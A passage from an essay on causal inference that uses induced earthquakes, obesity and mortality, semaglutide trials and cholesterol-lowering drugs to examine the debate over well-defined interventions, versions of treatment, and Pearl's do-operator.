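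Experimenters can also trigger earthquakes without being able to choose their size. In April 2026 researchers injected 750 cubic meters of water into a fault under the Swiss Alps, aiming for a magnitude 1 earthquake. RTÉ's *Groundbreaking* reports that they produced about 8,000 earthquakes, the largest of magnitude −0.14, and that some occurred on faults they had not targeted. Eos' *Enhancing Induced Seismicity* reports that in earlier experiments in the same tunnel, the size of the earthquakes depended strongly on how the water was injected. Injecting water into a fault is therefore a treatment with several versions.

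The San Francisco earthquake raises a further difficulty, because the Rangely team changed a different cause from the one Menzies and Price had in mind. Pumping in water raises P, which weakens the fault, whereas moving plates raise τ, the stress on it. At Rangely that stress was already in the rock, and the water only released it. We can reason from one cause to the other using the formula, in which a rise in either quantity can make a fault slip, much as we used Newton's formula to reason from the moon's monthly changes in distance to a moon twice as far away. The formula also shows that "friction between continental plates" is a loose description of the cause, since friction holds the plates until the stress overcomes it.

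This is a large extrapolation. The magnitude 6.9 earthquake in 1989 released roughly half a million times as much energy as the largest at Rangely, which was magnitude 3.1, and it began much deeper. Raleigh and colleagues claimed only that faults "at least in the shallow crust" obey the simple law. The main evidence that plate movement causes large earthquakes is that stress builds up along plate boundaries and that the ground on either side of a fault shifts when it gives way. Rangely adds direct evidence about one part of that account, the condition under which a loaded fault slips.

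The team also proposed drilling wells along the San Andreas fault in California, about 5 km apart, and pumping water out of some to strengthen the fault there and injecting it into others. Each injection would set off an earthquake of about magnitude 4.5, which the strengthened sections would stop from spreading. Every six months or so the wells would swap roles. This would let the fault slip by its usual 2 or 3 cm a year without the great earthquakes that otherwise come every 100 to 200 years. The team did not know whether water could move through the fault easily enough for the plan to work. According to Physics Today's *Looking back at a one-off attempt at earthquake control* (2016), the research never went ahead.

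### Does a cause have to be within reach?

If causes had to be things that people can change, fluid pressure deep underground would have become a cause of earthquakes only when people learned to drill that far. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) make this kind of argument in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* against a school of epidemiologists that includes Hernán, which they accuse of considering only interventions that people could actually carry out. Doctors believed that high cholesterol caused heart disease before they had statins to lower it effectively. BRCA1 mutations are in the same position now, so it would be arbitrary to accept one as a cause and reject the other. Medical researchers try to control causes, and they would have little reason to try if something became a cause only after they succeeded.

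In their own paper, they write that humans cannot cause an earthquake, although they add elsewhere that fracking might. The Rangely team had reported causing earthquakes about forty years earlier, so the limit of what people can do had already moved.

The argument shows that causes are not limited to what people can change now. It does not refute the view that a cause must be something people will eventually be able to change. Plate movement is a better counterexample to that view, since nobody expects ever to stop it. Vandenbroucke and colleagues also argue more generally that specifying a change is different from making it. We can say what we mean by a fault that did not slip, whether or not we could have held it in place.

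Daniel and colleagues agree with this last point and deny that their school ever thought otherwise. "Sufficient specificity is the ideal, and not feasibility," they write, except when the purpose is to guide an imminent policy decision. They cite a study that estimated how many intensive care patients would have died if none had caught an infection in the hospital. No known measure could prevent every infection, and any real prevention program would probably affect patients in other ways. Their school also studies how much of a treatment's effect bypasses some intermediate step. Researchers define this by imagining a patient who receives the treatment while the intermediate step stays as it would have been without it, which no experiment could guarantee for any one patient.

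These examples are convincing evidence that the school does not insist on feasibility in its research. VanderWeele, Hernán and two colleagues had already given its critics a similar answer in a letter. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), replying to that letter and two others, welcomed the clarification but complained that teachers still choose mostly feasible examples, and that to most epidemiologists an "intervention" is something a person does. They also said that nobody had adequately explained what makes an intervention well defined. The two sides now disagree little about feasibility itself.

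Even for earthquakes, it is harder to specify the alternative precisely. Vandenbroucke and colleagues offer "no earthquake" as a perfectly good alternative to an earthquake. But the plates near San Francisco would have kept moving, so without the October 1989 earthquake the fault might have slipped a year later, crept along harmlessly, or released its stress in many small earthquakes, as the Rangely team hoped to arrange. We don't need to choose among these to know how many people the earthquake killed that day, because the freeway that collapsed in Oakland would have stayed up in every case, but we do need to choose to know its effect on deaths over the next thirty years.

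## Obesity and death: one state reached by many routes

People can change their weight, unlike the position of the moon or a tectonic plate. But there are many ways to lose weight, and they may not have the same effect on the risk of death.

Doctors usually measure obesity by body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters. The usual threshold for obesity is 30. Someone 1.70 m tall has a BMI of 35 at 101 kg and 25 at 72 kg. Epidemiologists have long compared death rates across BMIs to estimate how many deaths obesity causes. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2008), Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that such estimates do not answer any clear question.

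### Several trials, one BMI

Hernán and Taubman imagine randomized trials that lower BMI by different means. One trial assigns obese people to an hour of strenuous exercise a day, another to a diet with fewer calories, and another to both. Even if every trial brought its participants down to the same BMI, the number of deaths could differ between trials. Vandenbroucke and colleagues, who reject the argument, illustrate it with made-up figures: exercise might prevent 100,000 deaths, diet 50,000, the two together 120,000, and liposuction none. The number of deaths prevented by "losing weight" would then depend on how people lost it.

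Death rates might differ depending on how people lose weight. Exercise strengthens the heart even if a person doesn't lose weight. A strict diet reduces muscle as well as fat. Liposuction removes fat from under the skin but not from around the liver and other organs. Smoking also keeps weight down, but we don't expect it to prolong life.

In a trial, the researchers at least know which method they used. A cohort study, which follows a group of people for years, usually records their weight but not how they reached it. Hernán and Taubman object that nobody knows "the actual procedure by which each subject achieved a BMI of 20", so the outcome a person would have at a BMI of 20 is too vague to use. A lean runner's survival shows what happens at a BMI of 20 reached by running, but the study uses it to estimate how an obese man would do at a BMI of 20 without specifying how he would get there.

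The vagueness also affects the other two conditions for causal inference. Adjusting for exercise means comparing only people who exercise equally, and whether a researcher should do it depends on which way of losing weight she wants to study. If it is an exercise program, she should not adjust, because that would remove part of the benefit she wants to measure. If it is liposuction, she should, because lean people's extra exercise would otherwise make liposuction look better than it is. Positivity also depends on the route. People with severe arthritis may have a low BMI, but hardly any of them got it from an hour of strenuous exercise a day.

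Hernán and Taubman therefore recommend asking how many deaths a particular change in diet or exercise would prevent. *Causal Inference* contrasts becoming obese, which has no set instructions, with receiving a heart transplant in a trial, where the protocol specifies the anesthesia, surgical technique, aftercare and anti-rejection drugs. A patient's potential outcome with a transplant is what would happen if the doctors followed that protocol.

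### Does water kill?

In *Does Water Kill?* (2016), Hernán shows how much detail a causal question needs. Water can drown people, but they also need it to live, so the title question has to be more specific. He first narrows it to whether drinking a swig of fresh water kills. He then settles other points that could change the answer: the water comes from the Broad Street pump in London between August 31 and September 10, 1854, when that pump was spreading cholera; the alternative is to drink only from other pumps; and nobody treats the drinkers for dehydration if they fall ill.

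In his view, researchers should stop adding detail once no meaningful vagueness remains, so they need not say which hand the drinker used to lift the cup. What they count as meaningful depends on what they know at the time. Boiling the water first would have made it harmless, but in 1854 most doctors blamed cholera on bad air and would not have thought to ask about boiling. John Snow, the doctor who suspected the pump, could not say what was in the water, but his question about the pump was still good enough to act on.

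Researchers rarely meet even this relaxed standard. *Inconsistent consistency* (Eisenberg-Guyot, Kezios and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 146 epidemiological studies that applied causal methods to observational data. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (Watson, Glass and Petito, 2025) reports that 29 of the 146 aimed to estimate the effects of hypothetical interventions, and that only one of the 29 clearly described how anyone would change the exposure. Hernán could take this as proof that the field needs his advice. Watson and colleagues think it shows that epidemiologists find the methods useful for reducing bias even when the intervention is vague. The count fits both readings because it does not show how many of the other 28 estimates would have changed with more clearly described interventions.

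### How specific is specific enough?

Vandenbroucke and colleagues object that the argument against treating obesity as a well-defined cause of death applies equally to exercise. An hour of strenuous exercise could mean running, cycling, rugby or boxing, which may have very different effects on death rates. To find out whether "running" is specific enough, we would need to know whether sprinting and middle-distance running have the same effect, and before that whether sprinting 100 meters has the same effect as sprinting 200. By this reasoning, we would have to answer infinitely many questions before we could ask a well-defined one.

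Under Hernán's standard, this regress stops once the remaining differences no longer affect the outcome. Nobody seriously thinks that the choice between 100 and 200 meters changes how long people live. Researchers can assume that such differences don't matter without proving it first, and correct themselves later, just as they assume exchangeability without being able to check it.

A treatment can also be defined too specifically. Daniel and colleagues acknowledge this, quoting advice from their own school that more precision brings a higher risk of violating positivity. If the treatment is lifting a stated weight for an hour before breakfast, almost nobody in the data will have done it. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, use a similar example to show that we would also learn little about any other exercise from the result.

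The reply defends exercise, but it applies to obesity too. If researchers may assume for now that different sports are similar enough, they may assume the same of different ways of being thin. The comparison then depends on how much death rates differ between routes, which could favor either variable. Broadbent and colleagues suspect that an hour of exercise is no better specified than the contrast between a BMI of 35 and a BMI of 25, and perhaps worse. For some conditions the route seems to matter little. Vandenbroucke and colleagues mention high blood pressure, which is generally worth lowering with any of the usual drugs, though they work in quite different ways.

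Broadbent and colleagues also ask what an intervention adds. An intervention on obesity changes some other variable, such as how much a person exercises. If researchers can imagine changing that variable and leaving everything else alone, they can imagine doing the same to obesity itself.

### To be or not to be obese

Pearce and Vandenbroucke defend this. They separate events, such as smoking a cigarette or an earthquake, from states, such as having high blood pressure or carrying a gene variant. Both have alternatives, since a person can exercise or not, and can be obese or not. The difference between a BMI of 35 and one of 25 is precisely defined.

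They describe a study that follows people from the age of 20 and records their exercise and BMI. To estimate the effect of either on heart disease, researchers would collect the same kind of data, adjust for factors that might make the groups differ, and run much the same analysis. A trial could randomize exercise but not obesity, but in their view this makes no difference in practice or in theory.

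They are right that the two studies would look alike. Hernán and Taubman worry about how to use the result. If active people live longer and the groups are otherwise comparable, a sedentary person has some reason to expect a benefit from becoming active. If thin people live longer, an obese person still doesn't know whether to expect the same benefit from dieting, surgery or a drug, because the thin people in the study may have done none of these.

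Pearce and Vandenbroucke also call the complaint about obesity largely a tautology. If "well defined" means that someone has specified an intervention, then interventions are well defined and states are not, whatever the facts. This is a fair objection to a careless version of the argument. But Hernán and Taubman also make a factual claim, that the same person with the same BMI could die at different ages depending on how they reached it, and its truth doesn't depend on how we define "well defined".

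Another of their arguments is that every estimate is an average. Researchers still estimate the effect of smoking even though people smoke differently, and they compare "10 pack-years" with none (a pack-year is a pack a day for a year). The comparison is apt, but it only partly helps them. Someone can reach 10 pack-years by smoking a pack a day for ten years or half a pack a day for twenty, and for lung cancer the longer habit is worse. Smoking plainly causes lung cancer, but the size of the effect of 10 pack-years depends on which smokers are in the study.

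Pearce and Vandenbroucke's biological argument is stronger. Excess fat keeps the body's tissues inflamed, which can lead to diabetes, stroke and heart disease, so obesity is more than a summary of a person's diet and exercise. They concede that BMI is a poor measure of fat. Amputating a person's arms would lower their BMI without affecting the diseases that obesity causes.

Broadbent and colleagues think the two sides may disagree less than it seems. They quote Hernán and Taubman's statement that causal effects "cannot be defined, much less computed" without well-defined interventions, which they take to mean that obesity cannot be a cause in its own right. In a later letter, VanderWeele, Hernán and two colleagues seemed to them to take a milder view, that states may well be causes but researchers are starting with easier cases. Broadbent and colleagues would accept that view, but they insist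 that other approaches to causation can already deal with states.

Daniel and colleagues propose a compromise on how to interpret the existing estimates. They draw on work by Hernán and VanderWeele, who showed that the estimate from a typical cohort study corresponds to an imaginary intervention that shifts many obesity-related factors at random, in roughly the mixture found in the population. Such an estimate is of little use for choosing a policy, but scientists can learn something from it about how harmful obesity is. However, nobody could carry out the intervention, and the mixture would be different in another country.

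### Pearl's tire

Pearl thinks the search for an intervention is unnecessary. He begins with a 2012 forecast that at least 44 percent of American adults could be obese by 2030, adding 66 billion dollars a year to medical costs. On Hernán and Taubman's view, such a cost figure is undefined, and one should instead talk about the costs of soda or of people's habits.

He replies that do(obesity = x) has always referred only to the smallest change that gives a person obesity level x and leaves the body's response to fat as it was, not to diet or exercise. He imagines Lady Nature making this change instead of a human experimenter. She can add 1 percent to the fat content of a certain muscle without altering the other things people would have to alter to get the same result.

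Physicists already talk this way, as he shows with the pressure in a tire. For an ideal gas,

PV = nRT,

where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. We can raise the pressure only by changing one of the other quantities. Take a tire at 20 °C. Pumping in a tenth more air raises the pressure by a tenth, and so does heating the tire to 49 °C, as long as it does not stretch. Heat also softens rubber, so the two methods have different side effects. Yet nobody thinks that the effect of tire pressure on a bumpy ride is undefined until we say whether a pump or the sun was responsible.

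The analogy works because physicists know exactly what pressure is. It is the push of the gas on the wall, however that push arose. BMI is much cruder, since two people with a BMI of 30 can have very different amounts of fat and muscle. Pearl accepts this, and says that obesity should be a list of many factors, some of them hard to measure. But if the list is short, people who match on every factor may still differ in ways that affect their survival. If it is long enough to prevent that, the effect has a definite size, but it is no longer obvious that "obesity" is a good name for the cause. Researchers who follow Pearl therefore don't have to specify how people became obese, but they have to define obesity much more carefully.

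Pearl also argues that Hernán and Taubman's criterion would rule out blood pressure, since its effects depend somewhat on how doctors change it. Yet nobody complains that blood pressure is poorly defined, and doctors around the world use it to communicate. Hernán can answer with his 2016 standard, under which little meaningful vagueness remains if different ways of changing blood pressure lead to nearly the same outcome. But this answer depends on evidence about drugs, and it implies that blood pressure became a legitimate cause only once that evidence was available.

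### What the two sides calculate

A small model with invented numbers shows how the two sides differ. Let E be 1 if a person exercises for an hour a day and 0 if not, let D be 1 if she follows a strict diet and 0 if not, let B be her BMI, and let Y be her risk of dying within ten years, in percent. Suppose that

B = 35 − 5E − 5D

Y = 0.4B − 3E + D.

Each point of BMI adds 0.4 to the risk. Exercise lowers the risk by another 3 points regardless of weight, and the diet raises it by 1, perhaps because it costs muscle. For a person who does neither, there are three ways to get from a BMI of 35 to one of 30:

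| Change | BMI | Risk of death (%) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 14 | |
| Exercise | 30 | 9 | −5 |
| Strict diet | 30 | 13 | −1 |
| do(B = 30) | 30 | 12 | −2 |

Hernán and Taubman want −5 and −1, because these are the effects of things people do. Pearl says the effect of obesity is −2, which matches neither trial. He does not dispute the other two numbers, since his model yields all three, and he agrees that a vague instruction has no single effect. He points out that telling people to exercise "at least half an hour each day" gives a range of results. In the same way, "get your BMI down to 30 by exercise or diet" gives anything from 9 to 13.

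To find the −5, researchers can run the exercise trial, or observe people who exercise and adjust for the other ways they differ from people who don't. The −2 is harder to find, but they could study people who exercise and eat enough to stay at a BMI of 35, whose risk in the model is 11 percent. Exercise alone accounts for 3 of the 5 points, leaving 2 for the change in weight, provided that the extra food does no harm except through weight. Pearl adds that a diet experiment can sometimes reveal the effect of obesity. One condition is that the diet affects deaths only through obesity, but this diet does not meet that condition, which Woodward also requires of an intervention.

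Estimating the −2 from observational data raises a further problem. Exercise and diet affect both BMI and the risk of death, so a researcher must compare people with the same exercise and diet. In this model such people all have the same BMI, so there is nothing to compare and positivity fails. Real people who eat and exercise alike do differ in weight, because of their genes, illnesses or medicines. The estimate then depends on those differences, and the researcher has to assume that their causes affect survival only through weight. Hernán and Taubman's question about the route therefore becomes a practical question about where the variation in weight came from.

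Pearl (2019), in his article on interpreting do(x), explains how the −2 can be used. Suppose a company develops a pill that lowers BMI by 5 and does nothing else. We can predict that it will lower the risk of death by 2 points without waiting ten years for a trial. If the prediction fails, either the model is wrong or the pill does something else as well. A route-free effect can therefore be useful and testable even if nobody can produce it directly.

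### Is consistency an assumption or a theorem?

The same model helps with a dispute over whether consistency is an assumption or a definition. Rubin treats it as an assumption, which can be false. In 2009 the epidemiologist Stephen Cole and the biostatistician Constantine Frangakis asked whether it was a definition instead. If Y(a) means the outcome of a person who has the value a, consistency could never be false. They suggested writing Y(x, k), where x is the value of the cause and k is the way a person came to have it. Consistency is then the assumption that the observed outcome equals Y(x, k) whatever k is, which can be false.

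VanderWeele replied in the same year that the statement contains two ideas that are better kept apart. The first is that the route makes no difference, so Y(x, k) is the same for every k. The second is that a person who in fact reached x by route k has the outcome Y(x, k). Hernán and Taubman's objection is to the first. The second is hard to doubt, although it could fail if an imposed hour of exercise had a different effect from a chosen one.

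Pearl answered in 2010 that consistency is a theorem, so it cannot fail. Suppose a woman in the model exercises, and so has a BMI of 30 and a risk of 9 percent. To set her BMI to 30, we replace the first equation with B = 30. Her BMI was already 30 and her exercise has not changed, so her risk is still 9 percent. The same holds for any variable in any such model, because replacing an equation with the value it already gave changes nothing.

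The woman's 9 percent is still not a good guide to anyone else's risk. A man who does not exercise would have a risk of 12 percent if his BMI were set to 30. On Hernán and Taubman's account, her figure is wrong for him because the two versions of "a BMI of 30" lead to different outcomes. On Pearl's account, it is wrong for him because she exercises and he doesn't, so the groups are not exchangeable. On either account, the researcher needs to find out about the exercise.

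The sides disagree about consistency because they mean different things by "if his BMI had been 30". Rubin and Hernán take the phrase as short for "if someone had done something to bring his BMI to 30", which is incomplete until we know what was done. Pearl takes it to describe the state itself, and he accuses Rubin of confusing a condition with the means of producing it. In his view, side effects come from the means, and a model needs to include them only to predict what a real policy would do.

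The theorem is true of models, but to apply it to real people, we have to assume that the equation for Y is correct and that B captures everything about a body's fatness that affects survival. If some people with a BMI of 30 have fat around their organs and others have it under the skin, and this affects survival, a model that records only BMI is wrong. Rubin's school would say the treatment has hidden versions, and Pearl's would say the model needs another variable. Definitions and proofs can't rule out such a difference, so researchers on both sides have to look for it in data.

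### What a weight-loss drug shows

Pearce and Vandenbroucke say that almost all interventions on states like obesity, including stomach surgery, exercise and diet, change people's risk by about as much as cohort studies predict. Their detailed evidence is about blood pressure, for which genetic studies, drug trials and cohort studies agree well, but the results of weight-loss trials are less consistent.

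The American Look AHEAD trial assigned 5,145 overweight or obese people with type 2 diabetes to an intensive program of diet and exercise or to ordinary support. People in the program lost 8.6 percent of their weight in the first year, compared with 0.7 percent in the other group. After nearly ten years, the program group had had 403 heart attacks, strokes and similar events and the other group 418, a difference that chance could easily explain. The drug sibutramine also reduces weight, but it raises blood pressure and heart rate. In a trial of about 9,800 older people at high risk of heart disease, 11.4 percent of those who took it had such an event, compared with 10.0 percent of those on a placebo. Its maker withdrew it from sale in 2010.

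Semaglutide, sold as Wegovy and Ozempic, imitates a gut hormone that reduces appetite. *Semaglutide and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Obesity without Diabetes* (Lincoff et al., 2023) describes SELECT, a trial that the drug's maker, Novo Nordisk, paid for. The 17,604 participants were at least 45, had heart or blood vessel disease and a BMI of 27 or more, and did not have diabetes. After two years those on semaglutide had lost 9.4 percent of their weight and those on placebo 0.9 percent. Over an average of 40 months, 569 people on semaglutide (6.5 percent) had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 701 (8.0 percent) on placebo. The drug reduced the rate of these events by 20 percent. Deaths from any cause were also lower, with 375 on semaglutide and 458 on placebo.

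Weight loss may not have saved those lives. In *Semaglutide and Cardiovascular Outcomes by Baseline and Changes in Adiposity Measurements*, Deanfield and colleagues (2025) tested how far the heart benefit depended on weight. The drug helped people with a BMI just above 27 about as much as it helped much heavier people. Among those who took it, weight loss in the first 20 weeks did not predict who would later have a heart attack or stroke. Waist reduction did, and the team estimated that it accounted for about 33 percent of the benefit, which would be about 44 of the 132 events that the drug seems to have prevented.

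These results favor Hernán and Taubman on the practical question. The drug appears to protect the heart partly in ways that have little to do with weight loss. It also slightly lowers blood pressure and reduces signs of inflammation, though a smaller waist may be one reason. Predicting the benefit from kilograms lost would have misidentified the patients who benefited most. The trial measured the effect of semaglutide, so we cannot assume that an obese person who loses 9 percent of his weight by dieting will get the same protection.

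They also complicate one of Pearl's examples. He says that if we knew obesity had no effect on anything we care about, we should send away a salesman whose miracle drug reduces it. That makes sense if the drug does nothing else, but if two thirds of semaglutide's benefit does not come from a smaller waist, a patient could have good reason to take it even if his waist made no difference to his heart.

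However, the 33 percent is the kind of number Pearl wants scientists to be able to state. To say that a third of the benefit came through smaller waists, we have to imagine people taking the drug but keeping the waists they would have had without it, which no trial could arrange. Deanfield and colleagues' estimate makes sense only if having a smaller waist has an effect of its own, apart from whatever produced it. The difference between the weight and waist results also supports Pearl's remark that BMI is a coarse measure of obesity, since waist size reflects the fat around the organs better than weight does.

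The estimate is much less secure than the 20 percent, because the trial randomly assigned semaglutide but not waist reduction. People whose waists shrank most may have taken the drug more faithfully or been healthier to begin with. Weight loss is even harder to interpret, because illness can also cause it. Daniel and colleagues quote a finding that people whose weight loss was unintentional or ill-defined had a 22 to 39 percent higher risk of death. If some people in the trial lost weight because they were getting sicker, this could hide a real benefit of weight loss in the others. So the fact that early weight loss did not predict heart attacks does not show that weight has no effect on them.

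In animals, researchers can get closer to an answer with pair feeding. One group gets the drug, and another gets no drug and only as much food as the first group chose to eat. If both groups become equally thin but only the treated animals have healthier arteries, weight doesn't explain the difference. An equivalent trial in people would have to control the meals of thousands of patients for years, and it would still only compare a drug with a diet. Finding Pearl's route-free effect would also require knowing what each does apart from reducing weight. For Hernán and Taubman the comparison would be enough, because a doctor has to prescribe one or the other.

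## Cholesterol: testing whether the route matters

There are too few trials to settle whether different ways of losing weight lead to the same risk of death. Cholesterol is a better test because several kinds of drug lower it by different mechanisms, hundreds of thousands of people have taken part in trials of these drugs, and many people inherit variants that raise or lower it from birth.

Cholesterol is a fatty substance that travels in the blood inside particles. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles can lodge in the walls of arteries and build up into the plaques that cause heart attacks. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles carry some cholesterol back to the liver. A total cholesterol test adds up the cholesterol in all of these particles, so two people with the same total can have very different amounts of LDL and HDL cholesterol.

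### One total, two risks

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines imagine researchers who find that high total cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets to lower it. The researchers do not know that LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. Different diets lower LDL and HDL in different proportions, so experiments on the diets give conflicting results. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when setting a variable to a given value does not determine the values of the underlying variables that affect the outcome.

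In their invented population, 20 percent of people have high HDL and 40 percent have high LDL, independently of each other. The last column of the table follows from those two figures.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 40% | 48% |
| low | high | medium | 80% | 32% |
| high | low | medium | 10% | 12% |
| high | high | high | 30% | 8% |

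If a person's total is low, raising it to medium by raising her LDL adds 40 points to her risk, while doing so by raising her HDL subtracts 30. Whether a medium total increases or decreases her risk therefore depends on whether the rise came from LDL or HDL.

As with the cyclists' hilly and flat routes, a randomized trial would not reveal the problem. If the drug in the trial happened to raise HDL, the researchers would report that raising total cholesterol protects the heart. Spirtes and Scheines prefer to report the whole range, from 10 to 80 percent, or to admit that the available information is not enough to give an answer. A researcher with some idea of how likely each version is could also average over them.

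### When versions are irrelevant

Spirtes and Scheines then change the risks to 10 percent for a low total, 30 percent for a medium total, and 80 percent for a high total. There are still two ways to have a medium total, but which one a person has no longer matters, because both carry the same risk.

These risks meet VanderWeele's condition that the route must make no difference to the outcome, but the condition may fail for another outcome. Spirtes and Scheines include a "Disease 1", which affects 20 percent of people with low HDL and 90 percent of people with high HDL. Even with the changed risks of heart disease, setting total cholesterol to medium has no single effect on Disease 1. Real drugs can also differ in this way. In a 2010 analysis of 13 trials, statins raised the risk of diabetes by about 9 percent, and nobody has found a clear increase with the other main drugs that lower LDL.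 The choice of drug might therefore make little difference to the heart but some difference to diabetes. VanderWeele's (2018) *eAppendix for "On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework"* adds that a coarser outcome also makes the condition easier to meet. A vague description of a treatment may determine whether a patient's blood pressure ends up above 130 without determining the exact reading.

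A researcher who has never heard of HDL can sometimes tell from data that the route matters. In the original example, among people with a medium total, 36 percent of those with Disease 1, who probably have high HDL, get heart disease, compared with 77 percent of those without Disease 1. If only the total mattered, the two groups should have the same risk. With the changed risks, both figures are 30 percent. So the researcher can test for hidden versions by checking whether anything else predicts heart disease among people with the same total. The test is not conclusive, since an ordinary confounder could produce the same pattern.

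### What an estimate means when versions matter

If the researcher measures only total cholesterol and compares people without intervening, the meaning of her estimate depends on whether the version of treatment comes before or after the treatment itself, as VanderWeele and Hernán (2011) show in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*. For example, a patient is referred for surgery before she gets a surgeon, so the surgeon is a version that comes afterwards. Researchers must then adjust for anything that affects both whether a patient has surgery and who operates, such as her health plan, even if it affects her survival only through the surgery and the surgeon.

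With cholesterol the versions come first, because a person's HDL and LDL add up to the total. Here the formula is

Σₗ E[Y | A = a, L = l] P(L = l) = Σₗ Σₖ E[Y(k) | L = l] P(K = k | A = a, L = l) P(L = l).

A is total cholesterol, and a is the value of interest, such as medium. K is the version, here a particular combination of HDL and LDL, and Y(k) is a person's outcome under combination k. L again stands for measured characteristics such as age. P(K = k | A = a, L = l) is the proportion with combination k among people with total a and characteristics l. Σₗ and Σₖ are sums over all values of l and k.

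The left side is the usual adjusted average, which needs no information about versions. The right side is the average outcome in an imaginary trial where each participant receives a version drawn at random from those that occur naturally among people with total a and the same L as her. The two sides are equal if people with different versions are exchangeable given L and consistency holds for each version.

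In the example nothing affects both cholesterol and heart disease, so we can leave out L. Of the 44 percent of people with a medium total, 32 have high LDL and 12 have high HDL. In the imaginary trial, a participant in the medium group therefore has a 73 percent chance of drawing high LDL and a 27 percent chance of drawing high HDL. The average risk is

0.73 × 80% + 0.27 × 10% ≈ 61%.

The risk for a low total is 40 percent, so the estimated effect of a medium total is an increase of 21 percentage points. This is a true average, although each participant's risk rises by 40 points or falls by 30, depending on the version of the medium total. If age affected both cholesterol and the heart, we would calculate the effect within each age group and then average the results, weighted by group size.

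Consistency holds here in a weaker sense than usual. A man whose medium total comes from LDL might be assigned the high-HDL version in the trial, and his risk would fall from 80 to 10 percent. Others would move the other way, and the group's average would stay at 61 percent. Daniel and colleagues explain that an average effect can still be interpreted if the imaginary intervention changes individual outcomes, as long as it leaves the average unchanged among people who already have the value in question and share the same characteristics.

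The average effect in one town may not hold in another. Suppose 60 percent of people in a second town have high HDL and 10 percent have high LDL, and the four risks are unchanged. Now 93 percent of people with a medium total have it because of HDL, their average risk is about 15 percent, and a medium total appears to lower the risk by 25 points. Cholesterol acts on the body in the same way in both towns, yet the effect of the total has changed sign. Hernán and VanderWeele (2011) discuss this obstacle in *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* for any treatment with many possible implementations, such as "prevention of obesity".

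Finding an L that makes people with different versions exchangeable is harder if the researcher does not know what the versions are. Alcohol, for example, raises HDL and also affects the heart in other ways, but someone who knew only about total cholesterol might not think to ask how much people drink. VanderWeele and Hernán acknowledge this limit on their result.

### Three ways to lower LDL

Because total cholesterol was ambiguous, cardiologists measured its parts, and LDL became their main target. But the effect of lowering LDL may also depend on how it is lowered. Three kinds of drug lower LDL in different ways. Statins block an enzyme that the liver uses to make cholesterol. Ezetimibe stops the gut from absorbing it. PCSK9 inhibitors disable a protein that destroys LDL receptors, which liver cells use to pull LDL out of the blood.

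To compare them, we need the benefit per unit of LDL reduction, where a unit is 1 millimole per liter (mmol/L), or 38.7 mg/dL. Reductions in risk compound, so if a drug lowers LDL by half a unit and multiplies the risk by 0.9, lowering LDL by a whole unit would multiply the risk by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The last column applies this rule to the main results.

| Drug | Evidence | Extra fall in LDL (mmol/L) | Fall in heart attacks, strokes and related events | Fall per 1 mmol/L |
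|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins | 26 trials, about 170,000 people (2010 analysis) | varied | varied | 22% |
| Ezetimibe | IMPROVE-IT, 18,144 people, about 6 years | 0.41 | 6% | 15% |
| Evolocumab (PCSK9 inhibitor) | FOURIER, 27,564 people, about 2 years | 1.45 | 15% | 11% |

In both IMPROVE-IT and FOURIER, participants took the new drug or a placebo in addition to a statin. Differences in which events the trials counted and how long they lasted explain much of why lowering LDL with a statin seems to protect people twice as well as lowering it with a PCSK9 inhibitor. When the IMPROVE-IT team used the definitions from the statin analysis and allowed for patients whose LDL they had not measured, events fell by 20 percent per unit of LDL reduction. The result is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 2 to 25 percent per unit.

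For evolocumab, the length of the trial matters most. In the statin trials, each unit of LDL reduction cut events by only about a tenth in the first year and by nearly a quarter in each later year. FOURIER showed a similar pattern, with evolocumab reducing heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 16 percent in the first year and 25 percent afterwards, or about 11 and 18 percent per unit. These figures are reasonably close to those for statins, though a little lower.

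A later trial of evolocumab, VESALIUS-CV, enrolled 12,257 people who had never had a heart attack or stroke. *Evolocumab Cuts First-Stroke Risk, Shows MACE Benefit Up to 8 Years* (Steinzor, 2026) reports that the drug reduced their risk of a first stroke by 24 percent, so people who have had neither event can also benefit.

### Drugs that raise HDL

In older cohort studies, people had about 2 to 3 percent fewer heart attacks for each extra mg/dL of HDL cholesterol. Drug companies therefore developed CETP inhibitors, which block a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into LDL. Four large trials, mostly in people already taking statins, tested whether these drugs protect the heart.

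| Drug and trial | Participants | Change in HDL | Change in LDL | Change in cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib (ILLUMINATE, 2007) | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | +25% |
| Dalcetrapib (dal-OUTCOMES, 2012) | 15,871 | +31 to 40% | almost none | +4% (could be chance) |
| Evacetrapib (ACCELERATE, 2017) | 12,092 | +133% | −31% | +1% (could be chance) |
| Anacetrapib (REVEAL, 2017) | 30,449 | +104% | −17 to −41%, depending on the test | −9% |

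Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure by about 5 mmHg and disturbed the body's salt balance. It was therefore not a surgical intervention on HDL, so its failure did not show that raising HDL is useless. Dalcetrapib is more informative because it changed little besides HDL, and it did not reduce cardiovascular events.

Anacetrapib reduced events, but probably not through its effect on HDL. It lowered the cholesterol outside HDL by 0.44 mmol/L. Statins reduce events by 22 percent per mmol/L, so that drop alone should reduce events by about 10 percent. This would account for the whole reduction, even though the drug also doubled HDL. Doctors now discuss this class of drug as a way to lower LDL. In *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL*, Buzby (2025) reports that a cardiologist recommends it for high-risk patients who cannot reach their LDL goals.

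If HDL has little effect of its own, raising total cholesterol would be harmful through LDL and roughly neutral through HDL. Total cholesterol would still be an ambiguous cause, but its effect would not change sign as it does in Spirtes and Scheines's example, which came a few years before the evidence on HDL.

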